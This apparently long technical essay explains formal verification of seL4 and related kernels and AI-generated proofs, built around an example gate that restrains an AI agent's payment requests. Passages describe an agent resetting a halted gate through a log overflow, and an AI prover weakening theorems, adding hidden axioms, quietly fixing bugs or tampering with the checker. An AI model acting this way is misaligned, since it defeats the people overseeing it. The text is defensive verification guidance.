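Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. Even if code has improved since that estimate, such a system still has thousands of faults. Linux has about ten critical exploits a year. A microkernel reduces the risk by keeping only the functions that need privileged mode and running the rest, including file systems and device drivers, as ordinary programs. This shrinks the kernel to tens of thousands of lines, but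 commercial microkernels such as QNX and INTEGRITY have had critical vulnerabilities too.

seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines. In July 2009 its developers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe seL4 at three levels of detail in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. The differences are easiest to see in the scheduler, which chooses the program to run next. The abstract specification requires only that the scheduler choose some program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle. The executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype, requires the scheduler to choose the ready program with the highest priority and let programs of equal priority take turns. The C code implements this rule with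 arrays and linked lists.

The executable specification refines the abstract one because choosing the ready program with the highest priority is one way of choosing a ready program. A scheduler that sometimes chose a program still waiting for a message would not refine the abstract specification.

To prove refinement, engineers define a relation R that links each state of the detailed version to a state of the abstract version. They then prove that whenever R(s, σ) holds and the detailed version can move from s to s′, the abstract version can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds. By induction, every sequence of steps in the detailed version has a matching sequence in the abstract one. seL4's developers proved refinement once between the executable and abstract specifications and once between the C code and the executable specification. Together, the two results show that the C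 code refines the abstract specification.

The proof also has to account for the programs that run on the kernel. In the developers' model, a program can change any memory it has access to, in any way, and can make any request at any time, so the proof covers hostile programs as well as careless ones.

Engineers wrote the proof by hand in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step and automates some of the easier ones. This takes far more work than model checking, but it doesn't require the computer to visit every state.

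### The example gate in C

The gate's table can serve as its abstract specification. A C programmer might turn it into this function, which returns 1 to permit a request and 0 to refuse it:

```c
unsigned char state = 0;  /* 0 normal, 1 restricted, 2 halted */

int gate(unsigned cls, unsigned tier, unsigned amount,
         unsigned approved, unsigned alarm)
{
    if (state >= 2 || alarm) {
        state = 2;
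        return 0;
    }
    if (!approved && cls >= 12) {
        state = 1;
        return 0;
    }
    if (!approved && tier == 3)
        return 0;
    return state == 0 || amount <= 100;
}
```

The table has three working states, but the smallest ordinary variable in C is a byte, which has 256 possible values. The relation R has to link each value to a state, for example 0 to normal, 1 to restricted, and 2 through 255 to halted.

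The proof then follows each path through the function. If the first condition is true, R implies that the gate is halted or the alarm is on, and in both cases the table requires a refusal and a halt. The function returns 0 and stores 2, which R links to halted, so the two versions still match. On every later path, the state is 0 or 1 and the alarm is off. In both versions, an unapproved irreversible request is refused and puts the gate in the restricted state, while an unapproved reversible request in tier 3 is refused and leaves the state unchanged. Only cleared requests reach the last line, which permits any amount in the normal state and at most 100 in the restricted state, as the table requires.

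Now suppose the programmer remembers that the specification allowed two bits for the state, with one unused value, and writes "state == 2 || state == 3" in the first condition. This version passes the full test of 1,048,576 cases, because those cases include only the values 0 to 3. But if a memory fault changes the byte to 4, the function skips the first condition, treats the gate as restricted, and permits 10,100 of the 262,144 possible requests, although it should refuse them all. The proof fails here because R links 4 to halted. An engineer could make the proof succeed by leaving 4 out of R, but then it would apply only if the byte never holds a value above 3.

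Proofs about code also expose errors that have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose the programmer adds a log with room for 64 entries, and the function records the class of each refused request just before it returns:

```c
log[n] = cls;
n = n + 1;
```

The 65th refusal writes past the end of the log. If the compiler placed the state there, the class of the refused request overwrites the state. A halted gate refuses every request, so an agent can return it to normal just by making the 65th refused request one of class 0, which sets the state to 0.

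The table contains no memory addresses, so a solver that checks only the decision formula will not find this error. A proof about the C code requires the engineer to show that n is below 64 at every write, which is impossible here. If the programmer makes n return to zero after 63, "n is below 64" becomes an invariant and the proof succeeds. seL4's proof includes this kind of check for every array and pointer in the verified code.

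### Errors the proof found

Student projects and an attempt to move seL4 to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification found another 144. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the executable specification, or places the programmers had forgotten to update after a change. For example, one chip signals "no interrupt" with the value 255, and the code handled this correctly almost everywhere but checked for zero in one place. According to Klein and colleagues, many of these mistakes could crash the kernel or create a security hole.

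The earlier comparison between the two specifications had already exposed the deeper errors. It led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half corrected bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. (NICTA (2009), the research organisation that developed seL4, reported a slightly higher total in its slides, with about 150 bugs in each specification.) Typical bugs were missing checks on the data that programs send to the kernel, and operations that temporarily broke an invariant that another part of the code relied on.

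So the proof did find errors in the specification, but only where the specification and the design disagreed.

### Integrity

Functional correctness means that the code matches its specification. This alone doesn't protect the gate, because the specification might let an agent overwrite the gate's memory. seL4's developers therefore proved further properties of the abstract specification, and the refinement proof extends these properties to the C code.

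seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies an object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, and lists what its holder may do with that object. The tokens are in memory that only the kernel can change, so programs can't forge them. A designer might give the agent a capability to send messages to the gate, and the gate alone a capability to send messages to the payment service.

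The integrity theorem states that when the kernel acts on a program's behalf, it changes only what the access policy authorises that program to change. The authority confinement theorem states that no program can gain more authority than the policy gives it. Together, they imply that the agent cannot change the gate's private memory, whatever code it runs and whatever requests it makes to the kernel.

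The theorems apply only if, among other conditions, the policy does not let the agent pass capabilities to separate components or take control of another program. According to seL4's own account of its proofs, isolated components must also not have write access to each other. If a designer mistakenly gives the agent write access to the gate's memory, the kernel will let the agent use it, and this will not contradict any theorem. Developers can reduce this risk with a tool that sets up the system from a written description of which components hold which capabilities. For some processors, seL4's developers have proved that the tool does this correctly.

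### Confidentiality and availability

Confidentiality means that a program can't learn anything without authorisation. It is harder to define than integrity, because a single run doesn't show what a program has learned. The definition therefore compares two runs. They start from system states that agree on everything that may influence the agent but differ elsewhere, for example in a password belonging to a program with no channel to the agent. After one step of each run, everything the agent can observe must still be the same in both.

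Ordinary refinement doesn't preserve confidentiality. Suppose a specification allows the kernel to set some visible variable to either 0 or 1. Code that sets it to a bit of someone's password satisfies the specification on every run and still leaks the bit. The developers had to remove all such visible choices from the specification and repair the earlier proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. They also had to change the scheduler, because its decisions could have carried information from one program to another. In total, proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, while proving integrity and authority confinement took 7.4.

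The example gate has no secrets, so it depends mainly on integrity. A gate that checked approvals with a secret key would need confidentiality too, but the theorem would not rule out the gate leaking the key in its replies to the agent, because the policy authorises those replies.

Availability means that one program can't deprive another of resources. seL4 never allocates memory from a common pool, so a program that wants the kernel to create something must supply the memory from its own share. As RISC-V International explains, the integrity proof therefore also implies the availability of memory, since no program can interfere with memory it has no authority over.

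Processor time has to be controlled separately, because an agent that never stops computing might keep the gate from running. This would only delay a payment, but it could be dangerous if the gate has to respond to an alarm. seL4's mixed-criticality version, for systems that combine critical and less critical tasks, can limit a program to, for example, 2 microseconds of processor time in every 10.

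The kernel can also cause delays. The functional correctness proof shows that every request to the kernel ends, but not how soon. When the developers first analysed the timing, they found that a response could take about a second in the worst case, and they redesigned parts of the kernel. By 2014 they had calculated an upper limit of 481 microseconds for responding to an interrupt, while the longest delay they had observed was 95 microseconds.

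### What the proof cost

Designing and writing seL4 took about 2.2 person-years. Proving its functional correctness took about 20, of which 9 went into tools that other projects can reuse and 11 into seL4 itself. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each of the roughly 8,500 lines of C. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for another kernel would take six person-years. They calculated a cost of $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 for software that has passed a strict security evaluation without such a proof. That comparison comes from the people who did the work, who had unusual expertise.

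Heiser reports that proof effort grows roughly with the square of the size of the specification, so a specification twice as long needs about four times the work. One reason is that developers must prove that every operation preserves every invariant. seL4's developers proved over 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof. Dividing a system into k independent parts could in theory reduce the work to 1/k, but the functions of a microkernel depend on each other too much for this.

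For the same reason, some changes take much more work to verify than others. An optimisation that took a day to write typically took two or three days to verify. But adding a new kind of capability that exists only until its first use violated assumptions throughout the kernel. That change affected less than 5% of the code and took about a person-year to verify. By 2026, years of changes and additions had expanded seL4's proofs to well over a million lines.

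To make the proof possible, the developers also avoided several features of C, such as "goto" jumps and pointers to local variables. They switched interrupts off during most kernel operations, which simplifies the proof but delays the response to urgent events. The verified kernel lost little speed. In 2014 it needed 227 processor cycles to deliver a short message, compared with 188 for the fastest unverified version. In the 1970s, a similar project at the University of California, Los Angeles, simplified a kernel for verification and made it about ten times slower.

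### seL4 in late 2026

Each proof applies to a particular processor type and set of features. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with newer results from Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Mixed-criticality version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | yes | yes | yes | design only |
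| Arm, 64-bit | yes | yes | yes (August 2026) | in progress |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | yes | yes | yes | functional correctness (June 2026) |
| Intel and AMD, 64-bit | yes | no | no | no |

In March 2026 Heiser still expected the mixed-criticality proof to take until 2027, but Proofcraft announced it in June. It establishes functional correctness on RISC-V, and the company is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm processors. Proofcraft didn't announce proofs of integrity or confidentiality for this version, so a designer can't yet get both strict time limits and proved isolation in one configuration.

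The confidentiality proof used to require developers to build a fixed timetable into the kernel for switching between isolated groups of programs. Proofcraft also removed this practical obstacle, and since June 2026 developers have been able to load several timetables, such as one with long turns for starting up and another with short turns for normal operation.

All of these proofs assume that seL4 runs on a single processor core, although nearly every modern computer has several. Proofcraft is working on a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, so each copy can still be treated as a single-core kernel.

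### Why several cores are harder

Suppose the gate with a running total permits payments up to a total of 1,000 and has already permitted 900. Two requests for 100 arrive at the same moment, and two cores handle them. Each core reads 900, calculates 1,000, permits its payment and stores 1,000. The company has now paid out 1,100, although each core followed the code correctly. A proof that covers only one request at a time would not reveal the error.

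The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one core use the total at a time. But then someone has to prove that the lock works for every possible order of the cores' individual reads and writes.

CertiKOS, a kernel from Yale University, showed in 2016 that this is possible for a complete kernel. It has about 6,500 lines of C and assembly code, and its developers organised the proof in layers. In the lowest layers, steps on different cores can interleave in any order. A proof about the lock then shows that while one core holds it, no other core can interfere. The layers above can therefore treat everything a core does while holding the lock, such as "check the total and update it", as a single step. This makes it possible to reason about one request at a time again.

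To make the proof manageable, the developers assumed that all cores see reads and writes to shared memory in the same order. Real processors sometimes reorder them to save time, so the proof depends on the code using special instructions to prevent reordering where it matters.

### Letting a solver do the proof

To avoid writing proofs by hand, Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperkernel*, started from xv6, a small operating system for teaching, and redesigned its interface so that a solver could check the kernel automatically. The resulting kernel has about 7,400 lines of code and handles 50 system calls (requests from programs) and other operations. The check took about 15 minutes on an eight-core computer.

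The main change was to remove every loop without a fixed limit. In xv6, for example, when a program asks for a second handle to an open file, the kernel searches a list for a free slot. The solver would have to consider every possible length of that search. In *Hyperkernel*, the program has to name a slot itself, and the kernel only checks that the slot is free. The untrusted program now does the search, and if it makes a mistake, the worst result is that the kernel refuses the request.

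A safety kernel can use the same technique. A gate that searched the company's records for a backup before permitting an overwrite would be hard to verify. If the agent has to name the backup instead, the gate only needs to check that backup.

In exchange, Hyperkernel's interface is less convenient, and programs written for xv6 need changes. The proof covers only a single core and leaves out the code that starts the kernel. The solver checked an intermediate form of the program, between C and machine instructions, so the final translation must still be trusted.

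### Amazon's isolation engine

Amazon rents out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers although several share one physical server. Software called a hypervisor keeps them apart, and an error in it could let one customer read another's data. For servers with its Graviton5 processors, Amazon has moved the critical part of this separation into a small component called the Nitro Isolation Engine.

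The arrangement closely resembles a safety kernel. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the large hypervisor still decides when to create a virtual machine and which resources to give it, but no longer has the privileges to carry out these decisions. It must send the engine a request for anything that touches a customer's virtual machine, and the engine checks each one.

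In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) names seL4 and CertiKOS among the project's inspirations. The team wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors, and proved functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity in Isabelle/HOL. It used two other tools to prove that the engine's locks work when several cores use them. The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 by the time Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented the project at a conference in 2026.

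Amazon put the engine into service before proving all of it. The proofs cover the main operations for creating, running and removing virtual machines, but Chong and colleagues list the management of attached devices and part of interrupt handling as future work. The proofs also cover only the Rust source code, so they assume that the Rust compiler is correct, whereas seL4's developers have checked the compiled program on some processors. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes independent inspection of the source code and proofs as a plan, so for now outsiders mostly have to rely on Amazon's account. Still, Amazon has judged this structure practical for a commercial service, which is better evidence of its usefulness than another research prototype would be.

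### Proving a much smaller component

The example gate is far easier to verify than any of these kernels. It has no loops, pointers or memory allocation, and its state is a single variable. If Hyperkernel's solver could verify 7,400 lines written for that purpose, a solver should easily verify a 16-line function.

seL4's costs point the same way. The original account of the proof, which Heiser co-wrote in 2009, gives the abstract specification a length of 4,900 lines. A specification for the gate might have 49. If the effort really grew with the square of the length, the gate would need a ten-thousandth of seL4's 11 person-years, or about two hours. This stretches the rule far beyond the systems it came from, and an engineer would spend longer than that installing the tools. But it suggests that for a gate of this size, proving the code would be a minor expense compared with deciding what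 the rule should be and turning requests into fields.

The gate would still need protection from other programs, but its builders can rely on seL4's proof for that instead of writing their own. Kocsis (2022), in *Verifying the seL4 Core Platform*, planned such a proof for a library of about 280 lines that runs on seL4. Other programs may interrupt the library at any moment, which would normally require the kind of reasoning CertiKOS needed. But seL4 can keep some data from changing unless the program itself makes a request to the kernel. For code that uses only such data, a solver can treat the program as if it ran alone. Heiser reports early signs that automatic tools can also verify other small components on seL4, most under 500 lines.

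The gate's builders would have to accept the assumptions behind seL4's proof, including that the hardware works correctly, and use a verified configuration. They could avoid the operating system by running the gate alone on a small, separate processor. The agent could then reach the gate's memory only through the cable between the two machines, and the code that reads messages from that cable would also need a proof.

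## Using AI to write the proofs

seL4's developers needed 11 person-years to prove that their C code matches its specification, which few organisations can afford. In 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs about real software in weeks. They had already become good at small tasks. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a set of 423 specifications and asked it to write a program for each, along with a proof in the language Lean that the program meets the specification. It succeeded on 95% of them, using up to 50 calls to the model for each.

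The builders of a safety kernel might hesitate to accept a proof written by an AI, because the AI can make mistakes and may even be the model that the kernel has to restrain.

### Checking a proof without trusting its author

In a machine-checked proof, each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. The solver's earlier result, that a halted gate never permits a request, looks like this when written out in steps:

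1. Assume that the gate is halted, so H is true.
2. Assume that it permits the request. Then its formula is true: ¬H ∧ ¬A ∧ (P ∨ (¬I ∧ ¬T)) ∧ (¬R ∨ ¬M).
3. Statements joined by "and" are true together only if each one is true, so ¬H is true.
4. H and ¬H contradict each other, so a halted gate can't permit the request.

Suppose an AI tries to prove the same thing about the gate with the misplaced bracket. In that gate's formula, ¬H appears only inside an "or". If the AI writes "so ¬H is true" in the third step, the checker rejects the step, as it would if an expert logician had written it, because no rule allows a proof to take one part out of an "or".

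Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is routine, so the checker can be a small program. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If the model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it, and the model has to try again.

However, the checker verifies only that the proof establishes a given statement. If the AI also writes the statement, or translates the program into the language of the proof, its reliability matters again. Tolmach and Klaus discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads development of the programming tool Claude Code. He asked a model to describe one of Anthropic's software packages in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. The bugs were real, but a proof about such a description applies only to the description. An AI translating the faulty gate might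 correct the misplaced bracket without telling anyone, and its proof would then apply to the corrected version but not to the program in use.

### Crash-free code in 123 libraries

One way to avoid a faulty translation is to prove statements about the machine instructions the processor runs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which the AI model Claude did this for 123 open-source libraries.

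The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to the library. The test implies a specification that no input should crash the program. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the team automatically converted the tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that these hold for every input up to 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

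The proofs cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers add to catch situations that should never occur).

A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (OpenNET and Smith, 2026) gives a total of 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion. If each entry point had its own compiled program of about that size, the proofs would total 143 million lines, so 180 million is more plausible than a billion.

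Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. In one case, certain inputs could make libexpat, a library that reads XML files, write past the end of a buffer. These bugs are good evidence that the method works, because a library's maintainers can confirm a bug without understanding the proof.

Exiting normally is a weak property, though, because the gate with the misplaced bracket exits normally on every request, and so does a gate that permits everything. This kind of proof is suited to ruling out errors like the overflowing log in the previous section. In one case Claude proved something stronger, that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard for the format. A company's payment rules have no published standard, so someone would have to write the equivalent.

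The proofs also cover the libraries only as the team compiled them, for RISC-V processors and with musl, a compact version of the standard functions that C programs rely on. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with a larger version called glibc. The proofs don't cover those programs. This matters less for a new safety kernel, because its builders can install the exact program they verified.

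### A whole program on an x86 processor

Eight days after Anthropic's report, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof for the more common environment, glibc on x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows why this is harder. Musl on RISC-V uses 14 instructions to compare two pieces of text, 4 of which can jump to another place in the code. The glibc version for the project's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. A simple program with glibc also runs about ten times as many different instructions before it reaches the programmer's own code.

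The project began in mid-September 2026 and used AI models guided by human experts. Its proof covers every run of one program, from when Linux starts it until it exits, including how it sets itself up, obtains memory, and reads and writes data. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind for x86 and glibc.

The theorem applies to a single-threaded program with all its libraries built into one file. It assumes a specific processor model. It also assumes that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. seL4's integrity theorem could support the last assumption, but the proof is for a program running on Linux, so the builders would have to adapt it to seL4.

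The theorem also allows the program to crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up, although it limits what the program may do before then, including what it may write. This would be acceptable for the example gate if the payment service treats no reply as a refusal, but not for a flight-control computer.

### Signal's encryption code

Google DeepMind tried to prove more than the absence of crashes. In November 2026 it announced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that had proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs concern a small command-line program that uses Signal's library to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. The agents worked on the version of the program compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture.

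They proved that messages stay confidential and authentic against attackers with ordinary computers. They also proved forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that the conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft. These results assume that the cryptographic building blocks are sound. A separate proof covers an attacker with a future quantum computer, but only for the secrecy of the first step, in which the two devices agree on a key.

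*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that human experts decided what to prove and that Signal's staff commented on the method. The experts' decisions and the description of the processor's instructions take up about 26,000 lines, which are unproved, so people have to trust them. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, 250 times as many, and Lean's checker verified them against the trusted lines. (The summary of *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) mentions only "over three million lines", which would still be more than 100 times the number of trusted lines.) The work took four weeks, and the agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to examine more closely.

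At 100 lines an hour, a person could read the 26,000 trusted lines in about six and a half working weeks, while reading the proof would take more than 30 years. But the trusted lines are more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification, and a mistake in any of them could make a theorem meaningless. The description of the processor is easier to trust than the rest, because other projects can reuse it and find its errors.

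To test the specifications, the team put two old bugs back into copies of the program. The agents produced machine-checked proofs that each copy violates one of the security theorems. This is much better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the copies secure, since an AI can also fail to prove something true. But the test covered only two bugs, both already known to the team, so it can't show how many unknown kinds of bug the specifications would miss.

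The proofs also leave out key generation. If the software chose predictable keys, an attacker could read the messages even though all the theorems were true.

### Accepted proofs that prove very little

In all of these projects, people took care over the statements to be proved. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what can happen when an AI writes everything, including the statements, in *Verified but Vacuous*. They used Dafny, a language in which programmers can add an "ensures" clause to say what must be true when a piece of code finishes. Dafny's verifier then tries to prove the clause with a solver. If there is no such clause, the verifier still checks other things, such as whether the code always finishes, and reports success if those checks pass.

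They distinguish three ways in which AI-written verified code can fail:

- The verifier rejects the proof.
- The verifier accepts it, but the proof has no connection to the written specification.
- The proof is connected to the specification, but the specification doesn't express what the user wanted.

The researchers rebuilt a 2025 system using Claude Opus 4.7 to measure how common the missing connection is. They ran it ten times on each problem in three sets of programming exercises and looked for an "ensures" clause that refers to something in the specification.

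| Exercises | Attempts | Accepted by the verifier | Accepted code with any "ensures" clause | Accepted code with a clause that refers to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

About 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs made no general claim about their results. They came with a few examples of expected results, which Dafny's verifier assumes to be true and which are checked only when the program runs. A company that saw only the 99.1% figure might conclude, without good evidence, that almost all the programs were correct.

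The problem is somewhat smaller than the 1.9% suggests. A clause such as "the result is twice the input" can be a good specification, but it doesn't count here if it refers to nothing in the separate specification file. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the original system's instructions to the model contained no "ensures" clauses, so the model was following its examples. They blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" percentage.

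Their own system rejects any code without the required connection. They added this check after an early audit in which about 27% of the accepted components lacked that connection. They then translated the accepted programs into Rust and ran them on hidden tests. On one set of exercises, 11.5% of the verified programs failed, and on another, 14.8% did. A faulty test or a translation error could explain some of these failures, but the most likely cause is a specification that misses part of the requirement. The paper gives an example in which the specification of "return the largest number" requires only that the result isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would satisfy that specification.

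These rates come from a model that stronger ones have since overtaken, on exercises that required it to derive the specification from an informal description. They are therefore a poor estimate for the example gate, whose specification is a table that people have written and counted, though they give good reason not to let an AI write that table alone.

### The human work that remains

Succinct, a cryptography company, had a similar experience on a project where people reviewed every definition. It had designed VEIL, a method for keeping data private in a certain kind of cryptographic proof. The argument that VEIL is secure was about 30 pages long, and no outside expert had reviewed it. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company used Claude to turn the main theorems and their proofs into Lean.

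Producing the proofs with Claude took people one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas experts often need ten times as long. Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own, and people spent most of their time on the theorem statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of revision. Claude's definitions were hard to read, and it could not find a good way to define an "interactive protocol", so people designed that part themselves.

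Some of Claude's mistakes were easy to overlook. It repeatedly confused "for every x there is a y" with "there is a single y that works for every x". For the example gate, this would mean confusing "Every irreversible action the gate permits was approved by someone" with "One person approved every irreversible action the gate permits", which is false if two managers share the approvals. Claude also defined attackers who knew less than real attackers would, so a proof could have held only against weak attackers. This mistake is less of a risk for the gate, because its theorem covers every request in every state and doesn't need to describe the agent.

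Dalal never caught Claude cheating. When a faulty definition made a theorem too weak, Claude sometimes proved the stronger version anyway. The work also exposed an error in the paper, which had claimed a slightly stronger form of privacy than one of the protocols provides. Dalal still recommends writing the statements and definitions by hand and using the AI only for the proofs.

### Accepting a proof about the example gate

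Suppose an AI delivers a proof that the C version of the example gate matches its table. The company should first read what the proof claims. Let s be the byte that stores the gate's state, let r be a request, and let R be the relation from the previous section, which links each value of that byte to a state in the table. The theorem should be:

for every s and r, if gate(s, r) = (a, s′), then table(R(s), r) = (a, R(s′)),

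where a is the answer and s′ is the new value of the byte. A reader has to check this line, the eight rows of the table, the definition of R and the ranges of the fields. All of it fits on a page or two.

Several small changes could make the theorem useless. If the AI created "table" by copying the C code, the theorem would show only that the code matches a copy of itself, and a misplaced bracket would appear in both and go undetected. If the AI added the condition "s is at most 3", the theorem would no longer cover the damaged values from 4 to 255.

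Some conditions are necessary, but then another component has to guarantee them. For example, the table covers only tiers 0 to 3, so the theorem has to assume the tier is in this range. If the encoder sends tier 4, the code's "tier == 3" test is false, and a normal gate permits a reversible action without approval.

A program can help with reading the specification. Vempaty and colleagues describe running a specification on examples of right and wrong results to check that it accepts only the right ones. The example gate is small enough to check every possible outcome. In each of the 1,048,576 cases, the gate can give two answers and move to four state values, which makes eight possible outcomes per case and 8,388,608 in total. The full table accepts exactly one outcome per case, so it should accept 1,048,576, including 112,500 permissions. The rule "The gate never permits an irreversible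 action without approval" accepts 7,864,320, or about 94%. If the AI had proved only that rule, a reader could tell immediately from the count that it was much weaker than the table.

Next, the company should look for axioms, which are statements that the proof uses without proving them. The Ethereum Foundation lists axioms among the things readers of a Lean proof have to trust, along with the theorem statements, their conditions and the tools that translate a program into Lean. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the placeholder for a missing proof. Proofs normally depend on a few standard axioms of mathematics, but not on axioms about the gate. For the version with a running total, an AI that failed to prove that the stored total never exceeds 1,000 might declare it as an axiom. The checker would then accept the rest of the proof even if the gate lacked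 the check that keeps the total within that limit.

The company should then run the checker itself, on a computer the AI can't reach, using the same files that people have read. An AI with access to the original computer could have changed the checker's settings or had it check a different file. A second checker, written independently by other people, would also help, because a disagreement between the two can expose bugs that neither would reveal alone (Lean, 2026). These tools do have faults. For example, the blogger kirancodes found a buffer overflow in the software that runs Lean programs.

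Finally, the company should put the mistakes described earlier, such as "below 100", into copies of the gate and confirm that each one makes the theorem false. The copy that recognises only 2 and 3 as halted also tests the theorem's conditions. If the AI has limited the theorem to values of s up to 3, the theorem still holds for this copy, and the company discovers the limit.

For each broken version, the company should ask for a specific case that violates the theorem. The failure of the old proof isn't enough, because a harmless change to the code can also break it. For the copy that recognises only 2 and 3, a suitable case is a state byte of 4 with the alarm off and an approved request for 50. The broken gate permits this request, but the table requires a refusal.

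For the gate's 16 lines of C, the company hardly needs an AI, since a solver or a full test is enough. An AI would be more useful for the code that reads incoming messages and turns them into fields. That code has loops, works with text of varying length, and resembles the libraries in which Claude found its bugs. Let parse(m) be the fields that the code extracts from a message m, and let build(f) be the message that it constructs from fields f. The company could ask the AI to prove that

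if parse(m) = f, then build(f) = m.

This rules out a payment request with two amounts, because build writes each field only once. A parser that rejects every message also satisfies this statement, so the company needs a second statement: parse(build(f)) = f for all valid fields f.

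## Checking what the proof leaves out

Suppose a company has proved that the example gate's C code matches its table and runs the gate on seL4. A forbidden payment could still go through if the compiler mistranslates the code, a network card overwrites the gate's memory, or a defective chip turns a refusal into a permission. None of these failures would contradict the proofs, which assume they don't happen. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions for the kernel, and any program that relies on the kernel inherits them.

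### The compiler

GCC, the C compiler that seL4's developers use, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and Heiser thinks it probably contains bugs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of GCC that mistranslated a comparison of two bytes, so the compiled program treated 1 as greater than 255. In a byte, 255 has the same bits as −1, so a compiler can confuse the two. If this happened in the example gate, a damaged state byte of 255 would count as less than 2. The gate would act as if it were restricted and permit approved payments of up to 100, although the C code refuses them.

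A compiler without bugs can also produce unsafe code. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places, and compilers may assume they never happen. Yang and colleagues mention a case from Google's Native Client, which confines untrusted programs. A routine clean-up of the source code introduced such a shift, and the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that does nothing.

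seL4's developers no longer have to trust GCC, because they use translation validation, which checks the result of each compilation. For the example gate, it would work like this:

1. A tool reads the compiled instructions and uses a formal description of the processor to derive a formula for the gate's answer and next state.
2. The tool derives a second formula from the C code, using the same definition of C as the proof.
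3. A solver looks for a state and a request for which the two formulas give different results.

If the solver proves that there are none, this compiled gate does what the C code does, even if the compiler has bugs. If the solver runs out of time, the developers may have to try other compiler settings. seL4's tool works only for certain processors and settings. It also relies on solvers that seL4's developers consider less trustworthy than Isabelle/HOL, which checked the rest of the proof.

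CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof about the compiler itself. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), if CompCert successfully compiles a program that never performs an operation without a defined meaning, the compiled program has the same observable behaviour as the source. Users don't need to run a solver after each compilation, but they have to use CompCert instead of GCC.

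The proof about the gate and CompCert's proof use separate definitions of C. If the definitions differ in some obscure case, both proofs can be valid while the compiled gate is wrong. Heiser calls the ambiguity of C a real problem for this reason. Translation validation avoids the problem by using the definition from the proof about the gate.

CompCert has a trusted base too. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists its parts, including the proof checker, the compiler that builds CompCert, an unproved front end that simplifies the source code, and unproved code that expands some operations into machine instructions. Engineers in the nuclear industry have accepted these limits. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes control software that they compile with CompCert, avoiding any language extensions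 that the proof doesn't cover.

### Assembly, start-up and memory

C can't express everything a kernel does. On Arm processors, seL4 has about 340 lines of assembly language, in which programmers write individual machine instructions. Some of this code saves a program's working data when the kernel takes over and restores it afterwards. If it restored one number wrongly, the gate could resume with an amount of 50 instead of 5,000.

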